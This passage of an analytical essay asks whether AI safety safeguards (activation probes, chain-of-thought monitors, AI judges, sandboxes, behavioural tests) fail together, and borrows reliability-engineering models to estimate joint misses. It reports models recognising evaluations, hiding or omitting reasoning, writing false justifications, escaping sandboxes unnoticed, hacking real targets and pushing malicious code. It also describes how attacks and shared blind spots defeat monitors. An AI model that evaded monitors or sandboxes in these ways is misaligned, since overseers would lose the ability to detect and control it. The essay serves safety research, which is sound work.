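- (1 − β) × λ for failures that affect the component alone;
- β × λ for failures that hit every component in the group at once.

*A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the β-factor model. The review attributes the model's popularity to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which suggests using it.

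Consider two shutdown valves on an oil platform, each of which fails to close 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both valves fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. If β is 0.05, the probability is about

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

A shared cause behind one failure in twenty makes the joint failure about six times as likely.

For AI safeguards, the miss rate m takes the place of the failure rate:

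joint miss ≈ β × m + ((1 − β) × m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.17, n = 3 and β = 0.3, this gives 0.051 + 0.0017 = 0.0527, close to the 0.0521 from the two-state formula. So the invented example amounts to assuming that about 30% of each safeguard's misses are common to all three.

A β of 0.3 matches the two-state results only for three safeguards. The β needed would be 0.36 for two safeguards and 0.06 for ten, so using 0.3 for ten would overstate the joint miss probability almost fivefold. The results diverge because the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every component, whereas an r of 0.8 in the two-state model leaves each safeguard a one-in-five chance of catching the case. Govardhan Rao and colleagues describe the same weakness in hardware, where the original model works well for pairs of components but predicts worse reliability than engineers observe in larger groups.

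### Why hardware values do not transfer

Industries that have measured β are one possible source for its value. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers there, but engineers had little data on how independent the equipment was. Based on the review, the report suggested values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

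For the two shutdown valves, raising β from 5% to the newly suggested 12% more than doubles the calculated probability that both fail. Even experienced engineers had overestimated how much redundancy reduces risk, and AI developers may make the same mistake.

But these values are weak evidence about AI safeguards. If β were between 11% and 20%, three safeguards that each miss 17% of cases would all miss the same case with a probability between 0.022 and 0.037. The maintenance records give no reason to prefer that range to the 0.052 from the invented example.

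Engineers can estimate β because people notice and report hardware failures, such as a valve that doesn't close when a technician tests it. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of such events at US nuclear plants that goes back to 1980. Two analysts check each event and outside experts review the results, though classifying the events still takes engineering judgement. No comparable record exists for dangerous cases that every AI safeguard missed, because usually nobody notices them.

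Values of β for hardware also vary with place and time. Hauge and colleagues found no common-cause failures in some equipment groups at some installations and an excessive share at others. Common-cause failures at nuclear plants became much less frequent after 1980, so the analysts moved the start of their data to 1985, then to 1991 and finally to 1997. AI developers replace their models and tools within months, so a measured β could be out of date before they had enough data to trust it.

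Data from a small group of components is also hard to apply to a larger one. Analysts do this with a correction factor, and in 2003 they lowered its recommended maximum from 0.85 to 0.50 because the old value had proved very conservative. A company that had measured how often two safeguards fail together would face the same problem if it added a third.

Where data are scarce, engineers estimate β from checklists, on which experts score such things as how well a system's components are separated, how similar they are and how well staff are trained. A company could draw up a similar checklist for AI safeguards, with questions about shared assumptions, tools and validation data. It might help people notice dependencies, but there would be no failure records to support the scores.

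The causes also differ. Hauge and colleagues' checklists cover factors such as material selection, corrosion and maintenance procedures, none of which resembles a mistaken belief about activations.

### Ranking what matters most

Risk analysts use importance measures to decide which event in a model deserves attention. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* describes several, based on slightly different ideas of importance. Two are especially useful here.

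Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that involves a given event. For the event "the foundation is unsound", it is 0.0512 / 0.0521, or 98%. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the event is certain to happen, divided by the present risk. If the foundation were certain to be unsound, the joint miss probability would be 0.8³ = 0.512, so the risk achievement worth is 0.512 / 0.0521 = 9.8.

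The digits match because the Fussell-Vesely importance equals the risk achievement worth multiplied by the event's probability, which is 0.1. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If q rises to 0.99, the Fussell-Vesely importance falls from 98% to 84%, but the risk achievement worth rises from 9.8 to 84. For a more confident developer, a smaller share of the risk comes from the case where the foundation is unsound, but the estimated risk would rise by a much larger factor if the foundation proved unsound.

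An analyst wouldn't find either number by ranking the safeguards one at a time. Suppose she lists three safeguards, gives each a miss rate of 0.17 and treats them as independent. A joint miss requires all three to miss, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100% and a risk achievement worth of 0.17² / 0.17³ = 5.9. The three safeguards rank equally, and the ranking omits the foundation they share.

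Adding the foundation's failure to the calculation as a separate event changes the ranking. If the company switches off one safeguard, the probability that the other two both miss is 0.073, only 1.4 times the present risk.

| Event | Risk achievement worth, safeguards only | Risk achievement worth, foundation included |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard is switched off | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| The foundation is unsound | Not in the model | 9.8 |

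The simpler model therefore leaves out the most important event and overstates how much the company would lose by switching off any one safeguard.

Assuming independence also removes the difference between switching a safeguard off and learning that it has missed a dangerous case. If the safeguards fail independently, the other two both miss with probability 0.029 in either situation. If they share a foundation, the other two both miss with probability 0.073 when the company switches the first safeguard off, but with probability 0.31 when the first was working and missed the case. The probability is higher after a miss because, unlike switching the safeguard off, a miss is evidence that the foundation is unsound.

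Birnbaum's measure is how much a system's reliability changes with the reliability of one component. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that its standard definition assumes independent components, so analysts can't use it when there are common-cause failures. Treating the foundation's failure as a separate event largely avoids this problem, because the analyst then assumes that the remaining causes of each safeguard's failure are independent. But the analyst has to identify the foundation before she can include it in the calculation.

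### When an adversary chooses the case

The analysis so far treats dangerous cases as if they arrived at random. A reader of an article on Dung and Mai's work in the online magazine Foom objected that such analyses borrow from the wrong industries, where equipment such as valves does not fail deliberately. The reader argued that an intelligent adversary can make failures coincide that normally would not, so studying whether they are correlated is pointless, except perhaps for current systems. The article's author accepted the criticism.

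The objection is right about fixed probabilities. Suppose the foundation is sound, and only one of 1,000 ways to phrase an attack gets past all three safeguards. A phrasing chosen at random succeeds with probability 0.001, but an attacker who knows which one works succeeds every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed something similar with a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well. It blocked none of the prompts optimised by their attack, because the attack moved the probe's scores for those prompts into the range for harmless ones.

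One reply is that the model then gives a lower bound on the adversary's chance of success. Even if she knows what the safeguards miss, she can choose a case at random, so her chance is at least the average. That average is 0.0521 if the inputs are right for ordinary cases. The bound is useful to a developer because a stack that looks too risky against random cases is also too risky against her.

Another reply is to change the inputs. An adversary who can fully exploit an unsound foundation makes r close to 1, and the joint miss probability becomes

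0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

about twice the earlier figure. This assumes that she gains nothing when the foundation is sound, which is optimistic. If she can also raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, the joint miss probability is

0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2125.

More than half the risk now comes from the sound state, and halving p would reduce the total from 0.2125 to 0.1141. The earlier result that a lower p barely helps therefore applies to accidental failures and weak attackers. Against a strong attacker, making each safeguard more robust could be very worthwhile.

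Correlation still matters, because an adversary has to get one input past every safeguard, which is harder than beating each safeguard with a different input. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a prompt fluent enough to pass a filter for odd text gains no advantage against a classifier that judges its meaning.

The attacker may also have to experiment where the developer can see her. If the foundation is sound and p has its original value of 0.1, a random attempt succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, so she would set off about a thousand alarms before getting through. A company that closed accounts after the first few alarms would stop most such attackers, but not one who could practise on a copy of the system.

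A shared foundation makes an attacker's task easier. If a probe, a feature and a steering vector all depend on the same direction in the activations, an attacker may need only one trick that moves the activations along it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research on combined classifiers that reached the same conclusion: an attacker who targets a property the classifiers share can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one. In their own experiments, risk estimates based on measuring each safeguard separately were lower than the risk they measured for the combined safeguards, wherever the data were precise enough to compare the two.

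## Whether other methods fail independently

A company that distrusts interpretability can add safeguards that don't use activations, but these help only to the extent that they fail on different cases. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, a vote among three versions rarely gives a wrong answer, because two of them would have to fail on the same input.

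### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

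Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One Irvine program failed 97 times, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of those cases. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.2. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any Virginia program.

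The shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. That mistake made programs fail together on only eight cases, so people can share a mistake without sharing many failures. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. The programmers had worked separately but misunderstood the same geometry and arithmetic. Similarly, two teams that never meet can learn the same wrong assumption about activations from the same papers.

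Writing a second version still helped a lot. By Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed on 702 cases in a million, and two programs picked at random both failed on about 13, a rate about 54 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on about 0.4 cases in a million, a rate about 1,900 times lower than the average program's.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. It is fair to object that the programmers were students, most with little professional experience, and that the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. The original paper partly answers the objection about experience, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.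 The paper also says that the result might not hold for other problems, and that it shows only that N-version programming can be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that the method fails.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it. Their argument is enough to shift the burden of proof to those who claim independence.

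### Why hard cases cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee's result about differences in difficulty follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Across all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

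If the methods failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be the first term alone. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence predicts.

Suppose that on 99% of inputs no program fails, but on the remaining 1% half of all programs fail. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and its square is 0.000025. The average of θ² is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as large.

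With two different methods, A and B, each has its own θ, and the formula becomes

both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, but it can also be zero or negative. If method B misses half of a different 1% of cases, the two methods never miss the same one, which is better than independence. A different method can therefore protect better than a second version of the same method if different cases are hard for it.

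### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test records what a model does, so errors in reading activations can't make it miss a harmful act. But it only covers what the model does during the test.

Models increasingly write that they might be in an evaluation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI found six of its models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, its coding tool. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

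The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen a similar change. In its earlier tests, four models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling its evaluation transcripts from real coding sessions, while Opus 5 scored 95% on a similar comparison. The tasks differ, so the two results don't measure a trend precisely. After testing Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for sabotage of safety research, AISI said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

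A test result can be too pessimistic about a model as well as too optimistic. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes an OpenAI study in which models that reasoned more about how someone would judge them followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

Behavioural tests and interpretability can still fail together when auditors read activations from test transcripts. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may have no plan to misbehave at that moment. Auditors would then see no bad behaviour and correctly find no bad intention in the activations, but both results would mislead them about what the model will do elsewhere. Reading activations from real use avoids this problem. Steering against evaluation awareness also links the two methods, because developers then rely on interpretability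 to decide how far to trust the test.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of dangerous behavior. This works only if the model needs written reasoning to carry out that behavior and writes down the relevant parts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, recommended the method but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

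In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing down its working, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by an outside team, reports a similar result, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a wider range of tasks, few of which were still too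 hard for Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

A model that needs no written reasoning to solve a self-contained maths problem that takes a student 40 minutes could also plan a fair amount of misbehaviour without writing it down. But sabotaging a company over several days probably still requires notes.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it once the text ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models can do on request and gave no figure for how often they do it in real use. OpenAI similarly reports that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors mainly when researchers instructed it to. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning.

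Astra's reasoning is also less informative than that of earlier models. The Stack reports that OpenAI found Astra often writes shorter chains of thought, some nearly or completely empty, that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI is confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause this.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about test questions and checked whether the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this test is harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing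 in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful under other measures.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. AISI thinks monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

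Reading a model's text has a different main weakness from interpretability. Someone who reads only the text will miss silent reasoning, but the activations must still carry it, so a good probe or verbalizer could find it. A mislabelled direction can make a probe fail without affecting the text. The verbalizer found signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 that the model had not written down, which is some evidence that activations can reveal what the text leaves out.

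Verbalizers share the most failure modes with chain-of-thought monitoring. Both give the auditor a readable account of why the model acted, and either account can be plausible but false. A long calculation missing from the chain of thought might also be hard for a verbalizer to detect, because the calculation could be spread over many layers and tokens and a verbalizer reads one layer at a time.

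### AI judges

An AI model usually reads these transcripts, because there are too many for people to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one frontier agent monitor another. If both agents come from the same model family, they have probably learned from similar data and may overlook the same things.

In a simulation run by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed the violation in 19% of these records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

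OpenAI's system card does not explain why, or give the number of records used in the comparison. The reasoning may have made the violation sound acceptable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research on a related weakness, where monitoring fails because the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Human review can also share the failures of the agent it checks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. Agents submit code with their own account of what they did and why, and human reviewers who read this account first tend to accept its stated intent. The researchers also warn that agents write the tests and documentation that reviewers later use to decide what looks normal, so if an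 agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests will gradually acquire it.

The 19% and 51% figures are worrying, but they don't prove that the models share blind spots. Testing that would require running a monitor from another family on the same records. If Claude or Gemini also missed 51%, the cause would be persuasive reasoning, not the model family. AISI could not easily make this comparison because OpenAI temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

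Replacing interpretability with AI judges would also leave some of the shared dependence in place, because interpretability already relies on language models to label SAE features, grade verbalizer descriptions and investigate flagged transcripts. A model that classifies half-truths as honest would pass them in transcripts and also mislabel any feature that detects them.

Several judges can fail on the same cases, as the 27 programs did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, which has revived interest in the idea. Versions written by a single model are likely to have more in common than programs written by students at two universities. The same concern applies to five copies of one judge voting on a transcript.

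### Access limits and sandboxes

Developers can also restrict what a model is able to do, for instance by withholding passwords or requiring a person to approve payments. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which resources it can reach and which actions it can take. A model with no route to the internet can't attack a website, whether or not anyone understands its activations.

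These limits fail for separate reasons. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

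The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The test also used a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result is therefore evidence of a risk in weak sandboxes with action-only monitors, but little evidence about strong ones.

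A simple configuration error can remove the protection altogether. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* recounts how Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, accidentally gave models access to the internet. Anthropic found that its models had then started hacking real organisations on three occasions, and OpenAI disclosed that the same mistake had let its models hack a real target. The two competing developers had the same failure because they used the same tester. In AISI's own tests in July 2026, where the models were meant to have internet access, Claude Mythos used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and standard security monitoring caught the attempt.

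A wrong theory of activations causes none of these failures, but interpretability can still affect the sandbox through the people who set its limits. If an audit finds no hidden goal, a company may give the model more access, so a mistake in the audit also weakens the sandbox. Help Net Security describes a slower version, in which exceptions to permissions accumulate and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Such a rule may not work, or there may have been nothing to flag yet. A company could avoid this dependence by fixing access limits in advance and keeping them however reassuring the other safeguards are.

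Access limits also fail to prevent many dangers. For example, a model that helps with safety research needs access to that research, and it could quietly do the work badly without breaking any restriction.

### Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques

Dung and Mai tried to map shared failures across the field. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave well and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

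- **Cost:** developers won't pay for the technique, or accept the weaker system that results.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Pretence:** models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
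- **Hard judging:** judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their table gives these results:

| Technique | How it works | May fail because of | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's outputs | Capability, pretence, emergent misalignment, hard judging, generalisation | |
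| AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs using written principles | Capability, pretence, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, generalisation | |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, pretence, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, generalisation | |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, generalisation | Cost |
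| Representation engineering | Researchers find concepts in the activations and change them | Pretence, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation | |

Representation engineering, which includes steering, fails fairly independently of other methods. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate, because debate can expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering works under nearly all the conditions that defeat debate. In the table, generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure conditions, so a company gains little extra protection by combining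 them.

The entries are judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. An entry means the chance of failure is non-negligible, which could be 2% or 90%. Two techniques that share one likely condition might therefore fail together more often than two that share four less likely ones. Cost also differs from the other conditions because it stops developers from using a technique at all.

Dung and Mai write that in iterated amplification, AIs working on different parts of a task may deceive or collude, but their table lists neither as a failure condition for the technique. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure conditions instead of two, and pretence threatens five of the seven techniques instead of four. Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure conditions. But representation engineering has as few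 as iterated amplification in the table, and fewer if the text is right.

In a similar slip, the discussion omits generalisation from the weaknesses of representation engineering, although both the table and the detailed analysis include it. This makes pairing representation engineering with debate look slightly safer than it is, since generalisation is the weakness they share.

The table leaves out a larger problem, which is that researchers may be wrong about what activations represent. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on models of any ability because it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour, but that assumption is the one in doubt. Their introduction mentions that the technique might fail if dangerous behaviour is not linked to stable internal representations, but the table covers only conditions that could affect many different techniques. Of their seven techniques,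 this problem would mainly affect representation engineering. If a company also uses activations in monitoring, auditing and evaluation, it would affect all of those too, but the table doesn't show this because it excludes monitoring and evaluation.

### Combinations with evidence of separate failure

The best measurements are for the Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were good at catching different kinds of attack, though attacks rewritten as stories were the hardest kind for both. With equal numbers of all five kinds of attack, the probe misses 16.5% on average and Flash misses 11.5%. If those misses were independent overall, both methods would miss 1.9% of attacks. Even if they miss independently within each kind, both miss 2.7%, about 40% more. The combination is still much better than either method alone. This evidence concerns users who ask for help with cyberattacks, and the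 two methods' misses might overlap more when the danger is a model with a hidden goal.

Strict access limits are the most convincing safeguard to combine with interpretability against hidden goals. Mislabelling a feature inside a model does not give the model a network connection, so the two safeguards should fail for separate technical reasons, as long as the company does not loosen the limits when its audits look good. This argument is based on how the safeguards work and has not been confirmed by counts of how often both miss the same problem.

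Chain-of-thought monitoring can catch written plans that a faulty probe misses. Activations may reveal what a model leaves unwritten, but most of the evidence for this concerns awareness of tests, not harmful plans. GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse as a monitor when it saw actions and reasoning together, so it would be sensible to have one monitor judge the actions before a separate one sees the reasoning.

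The case for independence is weakest for two AI judges from the same model family. It is stronger for behavioural tests that look for harmful acts a model commits openly, but if a test needs steering to show that it is valid, the test and the steering should not count as separate safeguards.

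## Testing for joint misses before relying on the safeguards

Knight and Leveson could count their programs' joint failures because they had a trusted program to compare the answers with. Nobody has trusted answers about a real model's hidden goals, so researchers test safeguards on behaviours they have planted in models themselves.

### Counting joint misses

A joint-miss experiment has four steps:

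1. Researchers plant one unwanted behaviour in each of a set of models and leave some other models clean.
2. They give every model to every safeguard. Whoever runs a safeguard does not know which behaviours the researchers planted, which models are clean or what the other safeguards found.
3. They record whether each safeguard caught the behaviour in each model.
4. They count the models that two safeguards both missed, and compare this with the number they would expect if the safeguards failed independently.

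The clean models reveal false alarms, which matter because a safeguard that flags every model never misses one.

Suppose researchers try a probe and a verbalizer-based audit on 200 models with planted behaviours:

| | Audit catches it | Audit misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe catches it | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Probe misses it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If the two failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

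200 × (40/200) × (50/200) = 10,

and chance would usually keep it between 5 and 15. The actual number is 30. The audit misses 75% of the models that the probe missed but only 12.5% of those it caught, so it helps least where the developer needs it most.

The extra joint misses could come from a shared foundation, or those 30 models could be hard for any method to catch. A third safeguard that uses only the models' text would help distinguish these explanations. If it catches most of the 30, the misses probably come from something the probe and the audit share. If it misses them too, the models may just be hard to catch.

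### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this kind of overlap for safeguards against harmful prompts. Three studies from 2026 tested tools for explaining a model's behaviour or finding what it hides. None of the three counted joint misses, but each gives some clues about them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, training on either example conversations or fictional documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

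An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model without knowing what it was looking for. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on each model.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts for the auditor. One of these tools, which made the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that use activations did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had document training and the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, success was a few points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

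Two tools with similar averages can still miss different behaviours. One tool gave the auditor summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that automatically probes models for bad behaviour. With the summaries, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

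Averaged over these two behaviours, the auditor missed about 39% of the time with the summaries and 40% without them. Independent failures would give joint misses in 0.39 × 0.40 = 15.6% of cases. Calculating each behaviour separately and then averaging gives

(0.734 × 0.359 + 0.063 × 0.422) / 2 = 14.5%,

so joint misses are slightly rarer than independence predicts. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate a difference, so this says little about the other twelve. But they have success rates for every tool on every model, and anyone with those rates could repeat the calculation for the whole set.

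One behaviour looks like a joint miss by the five activation-based tools. Four of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor rarely discovered this from chat, and none of the five tools helped. Another tool made the models write the user's messages, and the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the auditor to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with the milder training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

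This joint miss can happen even if the theory of activations is correct. Three of the five tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the behaviour may never have become active on any of them. The tools also all depend on the auditor. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. A joint-miss experiment should therefore record the tools' outputs as well as the final guesses, to show whether a tool or the auditor failed.

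### Gains over a black-box baseline

An auditor with an interpretability tool might succeed only because the model's answers reveal what the auditor is looking for. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by choosing whether each model would explain its decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car or break a safety policy. Each input had ten fields, and a hidden rule used one to four of them.

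A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned a false explanation that named only irrelevant fields. For example, a model's decisions might depend on whether logging is off, while its explanation cites whether it has access to tools.

The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. These are the percentages it got right, depending on what else it received:

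| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each field influenced the decision. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the model into words, and circuit tracing maps the steps between input and output. Only relevance patching clearly beat the baseline in all three groups. When the model's own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best.

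Zhong and colleagues also measured what the tools' scores depended on. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from which field was being examined and about 2% from whether the rule used that field. One way of reading SAE features had a similar bias, at 33% and 0.2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. An auditor who saw high scores for the same field from the logit lens and the SAE could take this as confirmation that the rule used the field, when both scores mostly reflected what the field was about.

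Another result suggests that the auditing methods can fail separately. The auditor that read false explanations named fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. The auditors with interpretability tools showed no significant bias of this kind. They never saw the explanations. Training the models to give those explanations could still have left misleading traces in the activations, but this apparently did not affect these auditors' results. The study reports averages for each tool, so it doesn't show how often two tools failed on the same model.

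### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied mistakes and oddities that models already had. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that takes two numbers called "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma misread the line in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names were causing the error.

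The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, with or without an interpretability tool.

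None of the tools helped. With the transcript alone, Opus gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one 81.4% of the time. The figure was 81.2% with an SAE, 80.8% with a verbalizer of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, and 81.0% with an activation oracle (a verbalizer that answers questions). GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them.

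All three tools changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the verbalizer, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for another tool. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the default did not matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

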